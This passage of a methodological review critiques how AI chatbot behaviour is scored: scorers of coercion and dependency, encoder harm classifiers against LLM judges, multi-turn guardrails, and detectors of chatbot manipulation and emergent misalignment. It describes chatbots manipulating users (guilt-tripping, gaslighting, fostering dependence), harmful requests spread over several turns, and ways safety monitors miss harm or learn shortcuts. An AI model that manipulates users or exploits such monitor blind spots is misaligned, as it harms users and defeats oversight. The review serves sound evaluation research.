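Manir and Oates report no accuracy figure for any of the four scorers, which rate autonomy, dependency, coercion and supportiveness. They do not give the scorers' error on held-out dialogues or compare individual ratings with ratings by people. The correlation of 0.668 is for the care controller's estimates of vulnerability. An untrained controller got −0.035, so training taught the network something about vulnerability, but this doesn't show whether the coercion scorer, a separate network, recognises coercion.

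Other researchers have checked similar labels against people, with mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues measured an alpha of 0.785 for emotional dependence on the AI, which appeared 178 times in their companion conversations, before their annotators settled disagreements. So people can agree fairly well about dependence, at least as it shows in what users write. Coercion seems harder to agree on. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes automatic scorers for persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents. Human annotators judged 83% of the coercion flags they checked to be correct. But where two annotators judged the same flag, their kappa was only 0.29, so the 83% depends partly on who was judging. Checking flags also can't reveal coercion that the scorer missed.

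The four scorers may not measure four different things, despite their different names. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which is about the validity of language-model tests, describes the usual requirement that a test should correlate with tests of similar phenomena, and only with those. The coercion scorer should therefore correlate more strongly with people's ratings of coercion than with their ratings of supportiveness. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if a mathematics test correlates no better with another mathematics test than with a history quiz, it is hard to argue that it measures mathematics in particular.

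Manir and Oates publish no correlations between the four scores, but the averages are consistent with the scorers measuring a single general impression of how nice a reply is. Compared with the baseline, the care-conditioned reply is worse on autonomy, dependency and coercion, while the reranked and DPO replies are better on all three. The properties themselves may improve and worsen together, so only ratings by people could show whether the scorers distinguish between them.

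### One annotator and 24 examples

The human evidence is a pilot in which one annotator compared the baseline's reply with the reranked reply on 24 examples, four from each category. The annotator preferred the reranked reply 14 times and the baseline's 10 times. Manir and Oates call the examples curated but don't say how they chose them or whether the annotator knew which system wrote each reply.

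An annotator with no preference would produce a split at least this uneven about 54% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate of preference for the reranker runs from roughly 39% to 76%, so the result is compatible with anything from a moderate preference for the baseline to a three-to-one preference for the reranker. Reaching the usual threshold for statistical significance would have required 18 wins out of 24.

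How large would a proper study have to be? The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a preference that really exists. If *p* is the true share of comparisons that the reranker wins, the required number is approximately

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p* at 14/24, or 58.3%, the answer is about 280 comparisons. They would need to come from several people, because 280 judgements by one annotator would only establish that annotator's taste.

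The formula is a guide for planning the next study. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, advise against using an experiment's own result to calculate its power. Their example of an undersized study is about the size of the pilot. If 65% of people truly prefer one of two dialogue systems, a sample of 25 people will detect this only about 30% of the time. When it does, it will overstate the preference, because a significant result with 25 people requires at least 18 votes, or 72%.

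The annotator also rated both replies on the four properties. When these ratings were combined into a utility, the reranked replies averaged 0.39 higher, compared with 0.25 higher on the test set according to the scorers. Over 24 examples, 0.39 adds up to 9.4 utility points, about the same as rating coercion one point lower for the reranked reply in seven or eight examples. Manir and Oates don't report the spread of the ratings or the averages for each property, so it is unknown whether the annotator noticed the drop in coercion, which accounted for most of the gain measured by the scorers.

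The annotator favoured the reranked reply less often than the scorers did. On 200 test examples, the scorers rated the reranked reply above the baseline's 136 times, equal 58 times and below it 6 times, which is a 96% win rate excluding ties. If the pilot examples were similar, the scorers would have rated the reranked reply higher in about 23 of the 24 pairs. The annotator favoured it in 14, and so would have disagreed with the scorers on at least nine. Some of this disagreement could be legitimate, because a person may prefer a reply for reasons outside the four properties. Manir and Oates already have the data to compare the annotator's ratings with the scorers' pair by pair, which would be more informative than the two averages.

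### Ten conversations from ESConv

Manir and Oates also tried the scorers on ESConv, a collection of text conversations in which one person gives another emotional support. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, recruited crowdworkers for both roles and trained the supporters. Only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed. The researchers kept 1,053 conversations that showed signs the support had helped, averaging about 30 messages each. Help-seekers rated their distress at an average of 4.04 out of 5 before the conversation and 2.14 after. The collection has since grown to 1,300 conversations, the size given in both *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) and Manir and Oates.

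ESConv has labels for the seeker's problem and emotion, the supporter's strategy and the seeker's opinion of the help. It has none for autonomy, dependency or coercion, so it can't be used to check the scorers directly. Manir and Oates had the baseline chatbot write replies to ten real conversations from ESConv, then ran the scorers on those replies. They left out the reranker, citing limited computing power, and they report no human ratings of the replies.

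| Baseline chatbot | Synthetic dialogues | ESConv |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3.79 | not reported |
| Dependency | 2.33 | 2.26 |
| Coercion | 2.05 | 2.08 |
| Supportiveness | 3.62 | not reported |
| Utility | 0.162 | 0.037 |

Manir and Oates attribute the lower utility to the difficulty of real conversations, where they describe dependency and coercion as "notably higher". But in their own figures, dependency was slightly lower on ESConv and coercion was only 0.03 higher. By the utility formula, these two changes together should have raised utility by about 0.03, but it fell by 0.125. Autonomy, supportiveness or both must therefore have dropped enough to lower utility by about 0.16, but the paper does not report those two scores. The whole difference could also be due to chance. If utility varied between conversations with a standard deviation of one point, an average over ten conversations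 would have a standard error of 0.32.

The more important claim, that a positive utility on ESConv confirms that the scorers "produce meaningful scores on real conversations", is wrong because zero has no special meaning on this scale and its position depends on the hand-picked weights. If Manir and Oates had given supportiveness a weight of 0.30 instead of 0.35, the ESConv figure would have been negative whatever the supportiveness rating was. If a positive utility did show that the scorers work, the care-conditioned reply's utility of −0.150 would show that they fail on the synthetic dialogues.

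Scorers that ignored the text could pass this test. If each scorer always returned its average rating from the synthetic dialogues, the utility on ESConv would be 0.162, which is positive and higher than the real result. A useful test has to include replies that should get different scores.

In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) ran such a test on an LLM judge that rated, from 0 to 3, how well a counsellor's reply respects the client's position and autonomy. They applied it to real counselling sessions that experts had sorted by quality. Counsellors' replies averaged 1.56 in the good sessions and 0.49 in the bad ones. A judge that ignored the text could not have produced this difference, though it doesn't prove that every rating is right. Manir and Oates could run a similar test on ESConv by scoring the human supporters' messages and checking whether, say, direct suggestions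 and open questions get different autonomy scores.

### The same scorers choose, label and grade

The limited human evidence matters more because the same scorers choose the reranked replies, label the DPO pairs and grade every system. Only an outside check could reveal a mistake that the scorers share.

Researchers in machine translation have studied this problem with far more human ratings. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call it metric interference. They distinguish direct interference, where a metric is used to pick among finished outputs, as in reranking, from indirect interference, where it shapes the model through training, as in DPO. In one experiment, they used COMET, a neural metric, to choose among 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while a simpler measure of overlap with a reference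 translation fell from 43.2 to 39.8. When they used metrics only to select training data, scores mostly improved across the different metrics.

Pombal and colleagues did not test DPO, but their results strengthen the suspicion that reranking inflates a system's grade more than DPO does. Chance could also explain the whole 0.07 gap between the two methods, because the averages come from only 200 of the 400 test dialogues, which raises the likely standard error from 0.05 to 0.07.

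Because a disagreement between two metrics doesn't show which one is right, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) used human raters in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They generated 128 translations of each sentence, used various metrics to choose among them, and had raters mark the errors in the chosen translations for 400 passages in each of six language pairs. Choosing with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, in which the model writes its most probable translation. In several cases the raters found the chosen translations significantly worse, although other neural metrics scored them significantly better. In one example, the Chinese source said that a seller had not yet shipped an item, but two metrics gave a higher score to a fluent translation saying that the item was out of stock.

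Earlier studies found that people did prefer translations chosen this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the gains used to come from fluency, which modern models already have, so the metrics' errors now outweigh their benefits. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), who organise a large annual translation competition, warn that their automatic ranking may favour systems that rerank, and they base the official ranking on human evaluation.

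Choosing among five replies puts less pressure on a scorer than choosing among 128, so the distortion in the care-conditioned system may well be smaller. But the translation results rule out the easiest remedy, training a second set of scorers on the same dialogues and grading with those, because similar metrics tend to share errors. Kovacs and colleagues had more success combining the rankings of many metrics, and people preferred the resulting translations to greedy ones. The four scorers don't offer this protection because each measures a different property, so there is no second coercion score to compare with the first.

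Manir and Oates recognise that the gains might reflect patterns peculiar to their scorers. One of their two answers is that the human pilot points in the same direction as the automatic scores. That agreement was very easy to achieve. The automatic result was almost certain to favour the reranker, since the same scorers had picked its replies, so the pilot would agree whenever the annotator leaned towards the reranker at all. An annotator choosing at random would do so a little under half the time.

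Their other argument, that steady supportiveness shows the improvements aren't just wordiness or superficial changes, was already weak because supportiveness has a low weight. Average supportiveness is also suspiciously steady, at 3.615 for the baseline, the care-conditioned reply and the reranker. Averages over 200 replies from systems that behave differently would normally differ at least in the third decimal place. The most likely explanation is that the scorer returns nearly the same number for any reply, or responds mainly to the user's message, which is the same for all three systems. In either case, it couldn't have detected superficial changes. A comparison of reply lengths would have been better evidence against wordiness.

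### A study that would settle the question

A convincing study would need separate graders. Chen and colleagues used them when they trained chatbots with DPO for motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps clients towards a change they are already considering without pushing them. One family of models wrote candidate replies, another labelled the training pairs, and a third graded the results with no indication of which version had written each reply. The test conversations covered topics absent from training.

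The separate grader showed that training one chatbot against confrontational replies had a side effect. The trained version beat the original on respect for the client's autonomy in 61% of comparisons, but on keeping the client's goal in view in only 40%. When the researchers swapped the judges, the figures were 58% and 41%, so the result did not depend on one judge's particular biases. A similar loss could easily go unnoticed in the care-conditioned system, because a chatbot can lower its coercion score by dropping useful advice, and the supportiveness score, which should fall when that happens, hardly changes.

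In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), GPT-5.3 graded emotional-support replies that it had written, and a model from another company then graded the same replies. Seven of the eight effects in one analysis held up with the second grader. But two models can misjudge replies in the same way, so people still have to check the grades.

About 300 pairs of replies, each judged by at least three people who don't know which system wrote which reply, would be enough to detect a preference of the size seen in the pilot. This is feasible, since *Inter-Agent Influence* used 247 annotators to rate 300 transcripts. The raters should judge each property separately, so that the researchers can report agreement on coercion and on dependency instead of one overall preference. The sample should also include some pairs in which the scorers favoured the baseline. Otherwise, a rater who always preferred the reranked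 reply would appear to agree perfectly with the scorers.

A random sample would contain few strongly coercive replies. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) describes drawing extra replies in which an automatic judge had found uncommon behaviours. A person then coded 100 replies without seeing the judge's codes. The sample for checking the coercion scorer should include many replies it rated high, and enough it rated low to reveal coercive replies it misses.

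Direct comparisons would also work better than separate ratings from 1 to 5. The scorers measured an average drop in coercion of 0.16 points, or 4% of the scale's range. Card and colleagues estimate that even when raters are fairly consistent, a study of 100 items needs ten or more ratings per item to detect a difference of 5%. Chen and colleagues found that average ratings of their chatbots barely changed after training, while side-by-side comparisons showed clear changes. Their three human coders often disagreed with one another, but on respect for autonomy, the majority agreed with the automatic judge in 71% of the pairs that had a winner.

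Ratings of single replies would still not show how users are affected, and the text of a conversation can be misleading about that. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and measured their emotional dependence with a questionnaire. After adjusting for time spent, participants assigned to personal topics ended up slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything. Yet *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the personal conversations set off automatic detectors of emotional language more often. A dependency scorer that counted emotional talk as dependence would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

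The same kind of experiment could test the care-conditioned system. Researchers would randomly assign people to the baseline or the reranked chatbot for several weeks, then check whether the reranked group became less dependent and whether people who received replies with high dependency scores became more dependent. The experiment would need many participants because people in Fang and colleagues' study averaged only 1.45 on the five-point dependence scale after their first week, which leaves little room for a better chatbot to lower their scores.

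## Small judges compared with large language-model judges

A developer might accept a small scorer that is less accurate than an LLM judge because it is much cheaper to run. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy is lost, which Jeon and colleagues tried to measure for harmful content. They trained encoders with 150 million and 400 million parameters and compared them with guard models and prompted LLM judges. They reported that the encoders beat Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter guard model, at less than a fiftieth of the cost, but did worse than the best prompted judges. The cost advantage is clearly large, but the accuracy figures need more careful interpretation because the test labels can't be what the paper describes.

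### A panel of seven judges

The encoders belong to Ettin, the family that Weller and colleagues built to compare encoders with decoders. For training data, Jeon and colleagues sent 9,968 prompts, most of them meant to provoke harmful answers, to 16 chatbots in several variations. Their panel of seven automatic judges then voted on the 563,216 replies. Two judges were the guard models Llama Guard 3 and 4. The other five were general-purpose models with grading instructions, four of them following the methods of the public safety benchmarks AILuminate, SorryBench, JailbreakBench and StrongReject.

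Overall agreement among the panel's seven judges was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 (Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's to more than two raters), but it varied widely between pairs. The SorryBench and AILuminate judges agreed fairly well, at 0.67. The StrongReject judge and one that the paper calls the Claude judge agreed at 0.03, almost no better than chance, although both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. Their disagreement must therefore come from the instructions, or from how the researchers converted StrongReject's graded scores into a yes or no.

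Lim, Choi and Kim (*Reliable to Expressive*, 2026) found a similar sensitivity using human labels. They gave judges 520 replies from a financial safety collection and changed only the wording of the grading criteria. Llama Guard 3 was right 84.2% of the time with one wording and 59.6% with another. Since 60% of the replies were unsafe, a judge that always answered "unsafe" would have been about as accurate as Llama Guard 3 was with the second wording. Some larger models varied less. One with 20 billion parameters stayed between 92.2% and 94.6%, and a 12-billion-parameter judge that Lim and colleagues trained on many wordings stayed between 94.1% and 94.9%.

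An encoder avoids this problem because it has no instructions to reword, but its training labels fix its standard of harm. To change that standard, a developer has to relabel the data and train again, whereas the user of an LLM judge can edit the instructions. Needing to retrain is a serious drawback for properties such as dependency, where researchers still disagree about the definition.

For their filtered training set, Jeon and colleagues kept only replies that either no judge or at least five judges had called harmful. This raised kappa to about 0.81, but dropping the cases on which raters disagree increases agreement whatever the raters are measuring, so the rise is not evidence that the labels are more accurate.

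They kept all replies to the same question on the same side of the split to guard against near-copies appearing in both the training and test data. Manir and Oates report no such safeguard.

### The held-out test

For the main test, four chatbots answered 1,400 prompts from JailbreakBench and AILuminate, which the researchers had kept out of training. Two of the four chatbots had also supplied training replies, so the encoders had seen their style of answer before, but not the prompts. Removing failed runs left 42,899 replies.

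| Judge | F1 | Precision | Recall | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.767 | 0.743 | 0.792 | 5.1% |
| SorryBench (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.706 | 0.585 | 0.888 | 7.3% |
| JailbreakBench (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.615 | 0.781 | 0.507 | 3.1% |
| Encoder, 150 million | 0.547 | 0.519 | 0.578 | 4.8% |
| Encoder, 400 million | 0.449 | 0.304 | 0.854 | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.385 | 0.440 | 0.342 | 3.5% |
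| Claude judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.319 | 0.190 | 0.994 | 25.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.309 | 0.236 | 0.447 | 9.1% |
| StrongReject (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.289 | 0.172 | 0.900 | 25.1% |

The best judge follows the method of the benchmark that supplied 1,200 of the 1,400 prompts, which may have helped it. But it runs on a model from September 2025, and a current model might well do better.

The larger encoder has the lower F1, but the two rank replies almost equally well. AUROC, the probability that a scorer rates a random harmful reply as riskier than a random harmless one, is 0.939 for the smaller encoder and 0.929 for the larger, where 0.5 would be guessing. The larger encoder flags almost three times as many replies because the threshold that the researchers chose on their validation data turned out to be low for the test data. With a higher threshold, its F1 might have been close to the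 smaller encoder's.

The same caution applies to the claim that the encoders outperformed the Claude judge. The Claude judge missed only 0.6% of the harmful replies, but it flagged so many harmless ones that its F1 score was low. It would be the better choice for a developer who mainly wants to catch every harmful reply.

Jeon and colleagues recommend using an encoder as a first filter that passes suspicious replies to a more expensive judge. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Among 10,000 test replies, about 480 are harmful. The larger encoder would flag about 1,340 replies, including 410 of the harmful ones, so the second judge would review 87% fewer replies but never see 70 harmful ones. The smaller encoder would flag only about 500 replies and miss 200 of the harmful ones.

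### Where the test labels came from

According to the paper, the test labels come from the benchmarks and describe the prompts, and nobody labelled the replies. That would make the test nearly worthless for measuring how well a judge scores replies. A refusal of a dangerous request would count as harmful, and a judge that correctly called it safe would be marked wrong.

The results rule this account out. Precision times the share of replies flagged gives the share that a judge flagged correctly, and dividing by recall gives the share of all replies labelled harmful. For the AILuminate judge:

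0.743 × 5.1% / 0.792 ≈ 4.8%

Almost every judge's row implies the same share of harmful labels. The exceptions are the smaller encoder's, at 4.3%, and Llama Guard 4's, at 4.5%, so some of the figures printed for those two must be slightly off. The share would be far higher if the labels applied to prompts rather than replies. Half of JailbreakBench's 200 items are harmful requests, which alone would make up 7% of the test, and AILuminate's 1,200 prompts are meant to provoke hazardous answers. The Claude judge's results provide another check. It flagged 25.1% of the replies and caught 99.4% of those labelled harmful, so at most about a quarter of the replies could have carried that label.

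The labels must therefore describe replies, and they most likely came from the panel of seven judges itself. The seven judges' recall figures add up to 4.87, so a reply labelled harmful received an average of 4.87 harmful votes. That is consistent with a majority vote, which requires at least four, although other labels could produce a similar total.

The evidence is close to conclusive on a second test, which contains only replies on which the judges strongly agreed. All seven panel members have a precision of exactly 1.000 on this subset, which the paper attributes to how the researchers constructed it. Outside the panel, the encoders have a precision between 0.90 and 0.98, and two versions of Google's guard model ShieldGemma have about 0.10. One would expect this pattern if the harmless examples are the replies that no panel member flagged. The panel's recall figures now add up to 5.48,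 so harmful replies received an average of 5.48 panel votes, and the training filter required at least five. The same Claude judge's F1 rises from 0.319 on the full test to 0.999 here.

On the agreed subset, the encoders' F1 measures how well they reproduce the verdicts of the judges that trained them. The smaller encoder scores 0.800 and the larger 0.851, rising to 0.853 and 0.900 after training on the filtered labels. One small network can therefore imitate a panel of seven much larger judges well on clear cases. But if the judges consistently make the same mistake, the encoder can learn it and still get a perfect F1.

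Jeon and colleagues conclude from the higher scores on the subset that noisy labels limit the encoders more than their architecture does. But dropping contested replies removes difficult cases as well as mislabelled ones, so scores would rise whichever explanation is right. People would have to label a sample of the contested replies to separate the two explanations, and Lim and colleagues' set of 520 suggests that this is manageable.

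### Speed and cost

The cost comparison doesn't depend on the labels. Jeon and colleagues timed the encoders and Llama Guard 4 on 100 conversations, using a rented machine with eight GPUs. The smaller encoder handled 244.8 conversations a second, 187 times as many as Llama Guard 4, which handled 1.31. At the quoted rent of $22.03 an hour, scoring a million conversations would cost about $25 with the smaller encoder, $60 with the larger one and $4,700 with Llama Guard 4.

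The factor of 187 is the most favourable of several and applies when the machine receives conversations in batches of eight. It falls to 58 when they arrive one at a time. Llama Guard 4 gained almost nothing from batches, although graphics processors normally handle several texts together much more efficiently, so a better set-up might have made it faster. Even if the true ratio were only 20, it would affect which uses are practical for many developers. Scoring one reply in a thousand takes little compute with any judge, but reranking needs a score for every candidate, and a guard classifier used as a reward in reinforcement learning has to grade every reply the model generates.

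The researchers did not time the prompted judges, which beat the encoders. The evidence therefore supports replacing Llama Guard 4 with an encoder for this kind of content more strongly than it supports replacing a good prompted judge.

### Harm that builds up over several turns

Both encoders read only the last question and answer, so they give the same score to any two conversations that end in the same exchange. Suppose a user asks, "Should I tell them I'm busy on Saturday?" and the chatbot answers, "Yes, have a quiet night in." This is ordinary advice after a hard week, but if the chatbot has talked the user out of every invitation for two months, it adds to the user's isolation. Training on final exchanges cannot teach a scorer to tell these two cases apart.

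Jeon and colleagues' results illustrate this only partly. When attackers spread a request over several innocent-looking questions, the smaller encoder missed 51% of the harmful replies, compared with 31% for requests made in a single message. But the larger encoder missed only 12% of the replies to spread-out requests, its lowest rate for any technique. The researchers attribute this to its size, but the lower threshold must account for some of the improvement. These conversations also end in a reply that is itself harmful, so the last exchange still contains evidence of harm. The panel agreed least on this technique, with a kappa of 0.095 in the training data, so the miss rates may be based on poor labels.

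Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, built a scorer that follows the whole conversation. Their network, CRA-Net, has only about 52,000 parameters by their count, and its input is eight numbers per turn rather than the text. These include how far the topic has drifted from the start, how much sensitive information about people and organisations has come out, whether the chatbot is refusing less often than before, the length of the reply and the number of the turn. CRA-Net updates a running summary and its risk estimate after every turn, so it can raise an alarm before the conversation is over.

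Mishra and colleagues trained a small classifier on 600 harmful and 600 harmless dialogues built from templates, each with eight user turns. Its AUROC on held-out dialogues was 0.993. They then had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of every template and built a new set of dialogues from the larger pool. When the classifier was retrained and tested on this set, its AUROC was 0.829. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful dialogues, the share of harmless dialogues it wrongly flagged rose from 0.8% to 42.5%. GPT-4o-mini, judging the full transcripts, scored 1.000 on both sets.

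Manir and Oates's work lacks this check, and its dialogues also come from templates. The drop shows that a near-perfect result on template dialogues guarantees little, though their scorers might not do as badly, since DistilRoBERTa takes the text itself as input. Mishra and colleagues recovered much of the loss by adding a penalty when the network's summary revealed which type of threat a dialogue contained, and this version scored 0.919 on both sets.

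On conversations written by people, the original CRA-Net also reached an AUROC of 0.919. The test contained 750 conversations in which a user gradually escalates and 222 ordinary chats, all with three user turns. But AUROC measures only how well a model ranks harmful conversations above ordinary ones. With the threshold carried over from the synthetic data, CRA-Net caught 20.7% of the harmful conversations and raised false alarms on 1.8% of the ordinary ones. A developer could choose a better threshold using labelled conversations from real users, but synthetic data was appealing largely because it avoided the need for them.

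The ranking may also be easier than it looks, because the harmful and harmless conversations come from different collections and a scorer could do well by recognising the source. Mishra and colleagues are aware of this problem. In another test, all the harmful conversations had three user turns and all the others had one, so counting turns gave a perfect AUROC. They fixed the number of turns in the human-written test, but the collections may still differ in other ways, such as the length of the replies, which is one of CRA-Net's inputs.

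Two small guard models that read the full transcript performed very differently on the same human-written conversations. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.695, down from 0.996 on synthetic dialogues, while Qwen3Guard, with 600 million parameters, scored 0.997. (The paper also lists a 100% false-alarm rate for Qwen3Guard when it catches 90% of harmful conversations, which is inconsistent with an AUROC of 0.997, since that allows at most 3%.) A small model can evidently rank these conversations well, but a near-perfect score on synthetic dialogues was a poor guide to how well a guard model would do on human-written ones.

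CRA-Net is also slower than its small size suggests. The network needs 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation, but computing its inputs takes 73 milliseconds per turn. Llama Guard 3 processed the whole transcript in 84 milliseconds. In 128-turn conversations, computing the inputs takes 1.7 seconds per turn because the software reprocesses everything said so far. CRA-Net does provide a running score and some indication of which signal caused the score to rise.

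Mishra and colleagues suggest a use closer to autonomy support. A student might start by asking for hints and end by receiving full solutions, although each request looks reasonable. A scorer could track the move from explaining to answering. They did not build or test this version. It would need its own training data, because CRA-Net often did worse than chance on a type of threat when they left that type out of training.

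### Shortcuts

In the first set of template dialogues, CRA-Net scored an AUROC of 0.000 on conversations that gather personal information when it had not trained on that type. It rated every harmless conversation as riskier than every harmful one. The harmless versions discussed historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, while the harmful ones used invented names. The name-detection software found more names in the harmless versions, so the signal for sensitive information was stronger there.

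Researchers call this shortcut learning. A scorer that learns the stock phrases of a template poses the same danger. The model appears to work until it is tested on data in which the feature no longer predicts the label.

A 2026 experiment tried to detect misalignment in larger models with a two-billion-parameter scorer. Misalignment here meant a general tendency towards harmful answers that can appear after training on bad examples. An early version of the scorer learned from the replies of models trained on varying amounts of bad medical advice. It seemed to work very well until the experimenter added a control, a model with similar extra training on harmless examples. On programming tasks, the scorer flagged the control as often as the misaligned model, because it had learned the shortcut of recognising extra training of any kind.

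For the next version, the experimenter gave two copies of a 12-billion-parameter model the same amount of extra training, one on insecure code and the other on secure code, and trained the scorer on further examples of both. This time the scorer could tell the two models apart even on everyday questions, such as whether deli meat is safe to eat during pregnancy, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to act as a judge, could not. The difference was statistically significant but small.

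On programming tasks, the scorer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each identified the misaligned model's answer in roughly two-thirds of pairs. But the scorer missed a type of security hole that was not in its training examples, while Sonnet caught it. A specialised scorer can detect differences too subtle for a general judge to detect and still miss an obvious fault of a kind it has not seen in training.

For a coercion scorer, the equivalent control is a set of replies that match the coercive ones in length, warmth, topic and vocabulary but put no pressure on the user. A scorer that gives both sets similar ratings is measuring something other than coercion. Manir and Oates could generate such pairs from their existing templates with little extra work.

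### Detecting manipulation

*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) used human labels to compare small and large judges on a property much closer to coercion. Three large models wrote its conversations, in which a chatbot steers a user towards a choice, such as a premium subscription. Most prompts prescribed one of seven manipulative tactics, while others asked the chatbot only to be persuasive or helpful. Several of the tactics, including guilt-tripping and fear enhancement, are forms of coercion as Manir and Oates use the term. Gaslighting, defined as making users doubt their own judgement and rely more on the chatbot, is closer to dependency.

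Seven annotators rated 553 conversations and saw manipulation in 84% of those with a prescribed tactic, 75% of the merely persuasive ones and 10% of the helpful ones. Contro and colleagues trained a small two-stage detector on whole conversations. An encoder called BERT turns each sentence into numbers, and a second network reads these in order. The large language models received definitions of the tactics and, in some runs, five labelled examples.

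Averaged over all categories, the small detector had an F1 of 0.61 and the best large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 0.62. Contro and colleagues call this comparable performance, but the average conceals a clear pattern:

| Category | Agreement between people (alpha) | F1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | F1, small detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any manipulation | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Peer pressure | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
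| Fear enhancement | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Gaslighting | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Negging (making the user feel inadequate) | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Gemini is clearly better in the two categories on which annotators agree most, while the small detector wins mainly where they agree less. This may be because the detector learned from these annotators' ratings and could pick up their habits, whereas Gemini was given little more than the definitions. Another reason may be that the detector tended to report either no tactics or all of them. Contro and colleagues suspect that it was mostly judging whether a conversation was manipulative overall, which works well for common tactics but badly for rare ones.

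Even the small detector's F1 of 0.81 for manipulation in general is only slightly better than it would get by flagging every conversation. By the paper's counts, annotators saw manipulation in about two-thirds of the conversations they rated, so flagging all of them would give a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80. The small detector does distinguish between conversations, but its precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly 45% of the harmless ones, compared with about 29% for Gemini. Contro and colleagues reasonably conclude that neither is ready to monitor real conversations, where manipulation is presumably much rarer and false alarms would far outnumber correct ones.

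The choice of small model also mattered. Two other encoders, which read the conversation as one long text, had F1 scores of only 0.48 and 0.52. The 553 conversations may have been too few to train them properly. The researchers also don't report keeping conversations about the same scenario together when they split the data, as Jeon and colleagues did with their questions, so the small detectors may have scored higher because they were tested on scenarios they had seen in training.

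More data would not remove the disagreement between annotators. An alpha of 0.23 for guilt-tripping means annotators who had passed a screening test on the definitions still disagreed about most of the difficult cases. When a detector disagrees with their labels, a test against those labels can't show whether the detector or the annotators made the mistake.

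## Judging psychological harm, checked against human and clinical raters

Clinicians agree fairly well about whether a user is in danger, but much less about whether a chatbot's reply was a good one. That is discouraging for scorers that rate replies for autonomy support or coercion. If people's ratings differ only by random error around a true value, even a perfect scorer's correlation with one person's ratings can't exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability. Reliability is the share of the ratings' variation that reflects real differences between replies. The limit is 0.89 when reliability is 0.8 and 0.55 when it is 0.3. Averaging several people's ratings raises the limit, but the average approaches a true value only if the errors are random, and they may not be for psychological harm.

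### Two clinicians and 94 messages

In October 2026, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, described a guardrail, a filter that blocks or amends a chatbot's replies, whose rules came from two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology. The trainees, both members of the research team, independently rated 94 messages from users, 19 of them in a pilot. For each message they chose one of seven categories, such as suicidal ideation, violent thoughts or no crisis, and one of five levels of severity. They also marked which of four safety checks were relevant to the reply:

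- It must include a crisis number if the user may be in danger.
- It must suggest professional help if severity is moderate or higher.
- It must not give a dose or instructions for a medication it names.
- It must not reinforce self-harm or disordered eating, for example with a calorie target.

| Judgement | Same answer, out of 94 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 81 | 0.79 |
| Crisis number | 80 | 0.59 |
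| Professional help | 76 | 0.50 |
| Medication | 93 | 0.88 |
| Reinforcement | 85 | 0.72 |
| Severity, exact level | 59 | 0.51 |

The highest kappa, 0.88 for the medication check, is among the least trustworthy because only five messages were positive. Judging by the figures, both trainees marked four of them and only one trainee marked the fifth. If one trainee had missed one more, kappa would have dropped to 0.74. In the pilot, kappa for this check was 1.0, but only one message was positive. The check for professional help has the opposite problem, with only 14 negative messages. Lyu and colleagues flag both results as fragile.

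Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when most cases fall into one category. In *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of how QAnon damages relationships, agreement about sadness was 90%, but kappa was only 0.26 because 96% of the posts expressed sadness. Any report of kappa should therefore include the numbers of positive and negative cases.

The trainees differed on at least one judgement for 53 of the 94 messages. For 52 of these, the team adopted the more experienced trainee's label, so the reference standard is largely one person's opinion where they disagreed. In the pilot, every disagreement about crisis numbers came from two unclear points of definition, including whether self-injury without suicidal intent counts. One trainee later settled both in writing.

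Lyu and colleagues then compared the guardrail with an LLM judge, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, which received the same rules. The trainees had rated only users' messages, so their labels could test just one check, whether a reply lacked a crisis number that the message called for. A text search for 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers, showed whether the reply included one.

Thirteen replies broke the rule, and the judge missed two of them. It also raised false alarms on 23 of the other 81, so about two-thirds of its alarms were wrong. The guardrail, in which the same model answers factual questions and fixed rules turn the answers into a verdict, also missed two but raised 39 false alarms. With only 13 cases, the judge's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 42%. Using the other trainee's labels, 18 replies broke the rule and the judge missed one. (The judge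 and the guardrail gave the same verdict in 35.4% of a larger set of 294 conversations, but this isn't an accuracy figure for either, since nobody had established the right verdicts.)

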